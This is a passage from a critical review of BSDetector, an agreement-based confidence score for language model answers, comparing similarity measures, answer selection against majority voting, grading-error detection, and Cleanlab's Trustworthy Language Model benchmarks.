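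Agreement scores were useful in practice even with these models. Gemini answered 28% of the NQ-Open questions correctly, but 63% of its answers that scored above 0.6 on the best agreement measure were correct.

### Is the NLI model worth using?

Chen and Mueller tested what the NLI model contributes by replacing their similarity measure with simpler ones. Word overlap (Jaccard similarity) divides the number of distinct words two answers share by the total number of distinct words in the two answers. Another measure compares the answers' embeddings. The table gives the AUROC for each.

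| Dataset | Word overlap | Embeddings | NLI alone | NLI plus exact match (BSDetector) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 0.896 | 0.866 | 0.892 | 0.951 |
| SVAMP | 0.917 | 0.888 | 0.901 | 0.927 |
| CSQA | 0.857 | 0.849 | 0.727 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.794 | 0.817 |

Chen and Mueller conclude that their similarity measure is essential, but the table supports this only for TriviaQA. Word overlap and NLI alone both average 0.83 over the four datasets. Word overlap is slightly ahead of NLI on the two math datasets and far ahead on CSQA, where it also beats the full BSDetector by 0.088. The full version does best on math, but that depends on the exact-match term, and Chen and Mueller didn't test exact matching combined with word overlap.

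This pattern fits the NLI model's weakness on very short answers, such as multiple-choice letters, where comparing the text directly works well. A trivia answer can be correctly worded in several ways, so word overlap counts harmless differences as disagreement. Bouchard and Chauhan found a similar pattern with embeddings, which did very well on AI2-ARC's multiple-choice questions but ranked near the bottom on PopQA's open-ended ones.

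Users can therefore choose how to compare answers based on the task. For numbers and multiple-choice letters, exact matching takes less compute and is probably at least as good, and Del and colleagues used it to test reasoning models. For short free-text answers, the NLI model is worth the small amount of extra compute. BSDetector users can make this choice by changing α, which by default gives more weight to the NLI model even on multiple-choice questions.

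### Errors that the model repeats every time

Every method based on agreement fails when a model gives the same wrong answer each time. Semantic entropy and Deg are then 0, EigV is 1, and observed consistency is close to its maximum, just as they would be if the repeated answer were correct. Taking more samples or using a better similarity measure doesn't help.

BSDetector at least has a second signal for these cases, self-reflection, which alone determines how fully consistent answers are ranked. It can't lower any score by more than 0.3, though. Chen and Mueller don't report the AUROC of self-reflection among fully consistent answers only, which would show how well this works. Their AUROC for self-reflection covers all the answers, including mistakes that disagreement between samples would have revealed anyway.

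Ou and colleagues' results show that self-evaluation can sometimes detect errors that agreement between samples misses. On TriviaQA without reasoning, P(True) scored 85.8 with Qwen3-4B, the highest of all 16 methods and ten points above Deg. With Llama-3.2-3B it scored 48.7, no better than chance. The self-evaluation methods also did better with the larger model in each family, so results from these small models may understate how useful self-reflection is in today's much stronger ones. But a model that lacks a fact, or learned it wrongly, may judge its wrong answer correct for the same reason it gave that answer.

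A second model might not share the first model's mistake, and a user can send it BSDetector's follow-up questions unchanged. Bouchard and Chauhan compared this kind of outside judge with self-judgment. For Gemini's answers, both judges were weak. The outside judge had the higher F1 score on NQ-Open, PopQA and SVAMP, while self-judgment scored higher on CSQA, GSM8K and AI2-ARC. They also cite a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller models judged answers better than one large model did, with less bias toward any one model's answers.

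A user could also ask the second model to answer the question independently and check whether the two answers contradict each other. This would expose a repeated error whenever the second model answers correctly or makes a different mistake. It would miss errors that both models learned from the same sources, and it could raise false alarms if the second model is much weaker. If the second model is much stronger, the user may be better off using its answer.

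## Can the score improve answers and automatic grading?

BSDetector's score can help choose a better answer and find an automatic grader's mistakes, but Chen and Mueller didn't compare it with majority voting, which takes less computation. Their experiment also doesn't establish their claim that discarding a grader's least confident verdicts can make its evaluations completely trustworthy.

### Choosing among several answers

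The model generates five candidate answers from the same prompt, and BSDetector scores each one and returns the highest-scoring candidate. It compares all the candidates with the same five chain-of-thought samples, so the model generates those samples only once, but the model must answer the two self-reflection questions separately for each candidate.

In the October 2023 version of their paper, Chen and Mueller estimate that the method takes ten times as much computation as a single answer. Generating five candidates and five samples takes ten calls, but the estimate seems to leave out self-reflection, which can add as many as ten more. They give no figure in the ACL version.

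In the paper's example problem, a tower has 32 blocks, of which four are blue, twice as many are yellow, and the rest are red. ChatGPT gave three different answers for the number of red blocks, 24, 16 and 20, which BSDetector scored at 0.137, 0.406 and 0.929. BSDetector returned the highest-scoring answer, 20, which is correct (32 − 4 − 8). With the paper's usual weights, two exact matches among the five samples would cap the score at 0.916, so at least three must have matched 20, and taking the most common answer among the samples would have worked just as well.

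The table gives GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy in the ACL version, in percent.

| Dataset | Standard prompt, one answer | Standard prompt, best of five | Chain of thought, one answer | Chain of thought, best of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 47 | 70 | 71 | 73 |
| CSQA | 72 | 73 | 74 | 76 |
| SVAMP | 75 | 82 | 78 | 83 |
| TriviaQA | 73 | 76 | 75 | 79 |

Selecting answers by score improved accuracy in all eight comparisons, but the 23-point gain on GSM8K probably comes from the reasoning in the samples used for scoring. A single chain-of-thought answer reached 71% on GSM8K, while selecting among standard answers reached 70% and takes up to 20 calls. The single chain-of-thought answer was also slightly more accurate on CSQA, but selection was ahead by four points on SVAMP and one on TriviaQA.

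When the candidates already used chain-of-thought prompting, selection raised accuracy by two to five percentage points. This gain is useful but small for the extra computation. If each dataset had 600 questions, two points would mean 12 more correct answers.

Selection also can't help when none of the candidates is right. On GSM8K with Text-Davinci-003, it raised accuracy only from 12.5% to 16.8%.

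### The missing comparison with majority voting

Majority voting, the original use of self-consistency, returns the most common of several sampled answers. It works when correct answers agree and wrong answers differ. The correct answer can win the vote even if the model gives it only 30% of the time, provided the wrong answers are all different. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K.

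Chen and Mueller could easily have included this baseline, because BSDetector already collects five reasoned samples. A vote among them would take five calls instead of 20.

For short answers, the two methods should usually agree. If the NLI model judges every pair correctly, a candidate's observed consistency is roughly its share of the five votes, and each vote adds about 0.14 to its final score. Self-reflection can add up to 0.30, so it can overturn a lead of one or two votes but not three. This helps only if self-reflection is reliable when the vote is close, and Chen and Mueller didn't measure that.

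BSDetector has a clearer advantage over voting when answers are long, because there are no identical answers to count. The selection experiments didn't test this, since all four datasets have short answers.

In theory, weighting votes by confidence can help. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives a simple example with two possible answers. If every correct response counts double, the correct answer wins with just over a third of the responses instead of just over half.

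A large recent test found no such benefit. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways to weight votes by confidence on eight open models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per question. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations beat plain majority voting. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. Althoubi used confidence signals that need no extra model calls, so BSDetector's follow-up questions might still help.

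Althoubi also found that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. This hurts both voting and observed consistency. But reasoning also leaves fewer mistakes to fix. The reasoning models got about 95% of these problems right with one sample, and voting over eight samples added only about one percentage point.

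### Finding a grader's mistakes

Developers often have one language model grade another's answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. BSDetector can score the grader's verdicts as it scores any other answer. A low score means the verdict may be wrong, regardless of how good the graded answer is.

Chen and Mueller first measured how well GPT-4 graded without this help. It marked 600 TriviaQA answers from Text-Davinci-003 as correct or incorrect, with these results:

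| | GPT-4's verdict: correct | GPT-4's verdict: incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 408 | 10 |
| Wrong answers | 88 | 94 |

GPT-4 graded 83.67% of the answers accurately, but it marked 88 of the 182 wrong answers as correct. Based on its grades, Text-Davinci-003's accuracy was 82.7%, but the true accuracy was 69.7%.

GPT-4 also rated 600 summaries as bad, fair, good or excellent, and Chen and Mueller converted these ratings to a scale from 1 to 4. The mean squared error against human ratings was 0.707, compared with 0.96 for giving every summary the average human rating. GPT-4 matched the human rating on 287 summaries, but it gave an excellent rating to only 7 of the 114 that people had rated excellent.

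In the human-review experiment, Chen and Mueller replaced GPT-4's least confident verdicts with the known human grades, and compared this with replacing the same number at random. On TriviaQA, a random review of 120 verdicts would catch about 20 of the 98 mistakes and raise accuracy to about 87%. Reviewing the least confident verdicts gave better results than random review on both datasets.

This is a sensible use of the score because reviewers spend their time where mistakes are most likely, and every answer still counts toward the final average. However, the experiment assumes that human reviewers never make mistakes, so the benefit may be smaller in practice.

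### Discarding uncertain verdicts

Chen and Mueller also tested a version without human reviewers. They selected 500 answers, discarded the 20% whose GPT-4 grades had the lowest confidence, and averaged the grades of the other 400. For comparison, they also averaged the grades after keeping all 500 answers or discarding 20% at random. They repeated the procedure 500 times. On TriviaQA, they reported that discarding by confidence consistently reached an accuracy of 1.0, which they took to mean that the evaluations were "completely trustworthy".

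It isn't clear what this accuracy refers to. The text describes comparing GPT-4's average grade with the average human grade for the full set, but the figure seems to show the accuracy of individual verdicts. For the summaries, the figure's error scale runs from 0.62 to 0.76, which fits the 0.707 for individual ratings. GPT-4's average rating was 2.55 and the human average was 2.59, so the squared error between the averages would be about 0.001.

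If the figure shows individual verdicts, an accuracy of 1.0 means that all of GPT-4's mistakes, about 82 in a typical set of 500, were among the 100 discarded verdicts. BSDetector would need an AUROC of at least about 0.96 for this. Its best result for TriviaQA answers was 0.828, although judging an answer is a different task from producing one.

Even perfect detection of grading mistakes would not make the average grade a reliable estimate of accuracy on the full set. Suppose a user discards 120 of the 600 verdicts, including all 98 mistakes. Every remaining verdict is right, but the average grade is between 80% and 85%, still far above the true accuracy of 69.7%. In most of its mistakes, GPT-4 had marked a wrong answer as correct, so discarding those verdicts mainly removes wrong answers and leaves a set of answers that is better than the full one.

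The 500 repetitions don't solve this problem. If each set of 500 answers came from the same 600, any two sets shared at least 400, so the repetitions are weak evidence of how the method would work on new data. A user who needs an accurate average could have people grade a random sample and use their grades to estimate how far off the automatic grades are.

### From demonstrations to a product

The ACL version also describes uses outside question answering. In one demonstration, a model helped lawyers draft documents. When asked to list the people and data sources that might hold evidence for a lawsuit, it wrongly answered that the text didn't contain this information, and the answer scored 0.04. A usable draft of a clause about document review scored 0.94. Chen and Mueller suggest that lawyers need to review only the low-scoring drafts, but two selected examples aren't enough to estimate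 how many bad drafts would score highly.

The other demonstration was a chatbot. When a user asked about the only survivor of the Titanic, it named Millvina Dean, an answer that got a confidence score of 13%. After a follow-up question, it said there had been 705 survivors, and that answer scored 93%. Chen and Mueller report that users found the scores helpful for spotting hallucinations, but they don't say how many people they surveyed.

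Cleanlab turned the research into a commercial product, the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). Athalye, Mueller and colleagues presented it in April 2024 in *Overcoming Hallucinations with the Trustworthy Language Model*. According to Cleanlab's documentation, TLM by default checks one answer against eight samples and uses self-reflection. Its "best" setting generates six candidates and returns the highest-scoring one. TLM can also use token probabilities (Cleanlab, *Cheat sheet / FAQ for TLM*), so its results aren't a direct test of BSDetector.

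Cleanlab published its own benchmarks of answer selection in October 2024. *Automatically boost the accuracy of any LLM* (Goh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the GPT-4o results, and *OpenAI's o1 surpassed using the Trustworthy Language Model* (Zhang and Mueller, 2024) reports the o1-preview results. The last column shows the share of the model's errors that TLM removed.

| Model | Dataset | Model alone | With TLM | Errors removed |
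| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | TriviaQA | 88.2% | 89.2% | 8% |
| | ARC (science questions) | 96.6% | 96.7% | 3% |
| | SVAMP | 95.0% | 95.2% | 4% |
| | GSM8K | 74.1% | 81.2% | 27% |
| | Diagnosis (from symptoms) | 68.9% | 69.3% | 1% |
| o1-preview | TriviaQA | 56.1% | 60.5% | 10% |
| | SVAMP | 69.4% | 71.4% | 7% |
| | Finding first names | 91.8% | 93.9% | 25% |

On its product page for the *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)*, Cleanlab advertises that TLM can cut errors by 27% for GPT-4o and 20% for o1. The GPT-4o figure depends on one dataset, GSM8K, and the gain on the other four was one point or less. The o1 figure depends on the name-finding task, where TLM reduced o1-preview's errors from eight to six in 98 examples. The other two o1-preview gains were five answers out of 114 and one out of 49, all on questions that Zhang and Mueller chose because GPT-4o had got them wrong.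 Neither benchmark compares TLM with majority voting.

TLM was more useful for withholding answers than for improving them. Goh and Mueller (2024) tested GPT-4o on more than 4,000 difficult factual questions in *Automatically Reduce Incorrect LLM Responses across OpenAI's SimpleQA Benchmark via Trustworthiness Scoring*. Replacing answers that scored below 0.25 with "I don't know" reduced wrong answers from 58.5% to 56.1% and barely affected correct ones. Adding answer selection raised correct answers only from 39.3% to 40.0%, while wrong ones fell to 54.6%. With a cutoff of 0.8, TLM removed over 84% of the wrong answers but also almost half of the correct ones.

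In January 2026, Cleanlab's chief executive, Northcutt, announced that the career network Handshake had acquired the company and that the team would now focus on producing training data for frontier models (*Letter from the CEO*, 2026). The letter doesn't mention TLM, so the future of the paid service is unclear.

Cleanlab created the public code repository for an open-source version, *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* (2025), in December 2025, about six weeks before the announcement. Users can run this version with their own API key from a model provider (Cleanlab's *Quickstart*), so they don't need Cleanlab's paid service.
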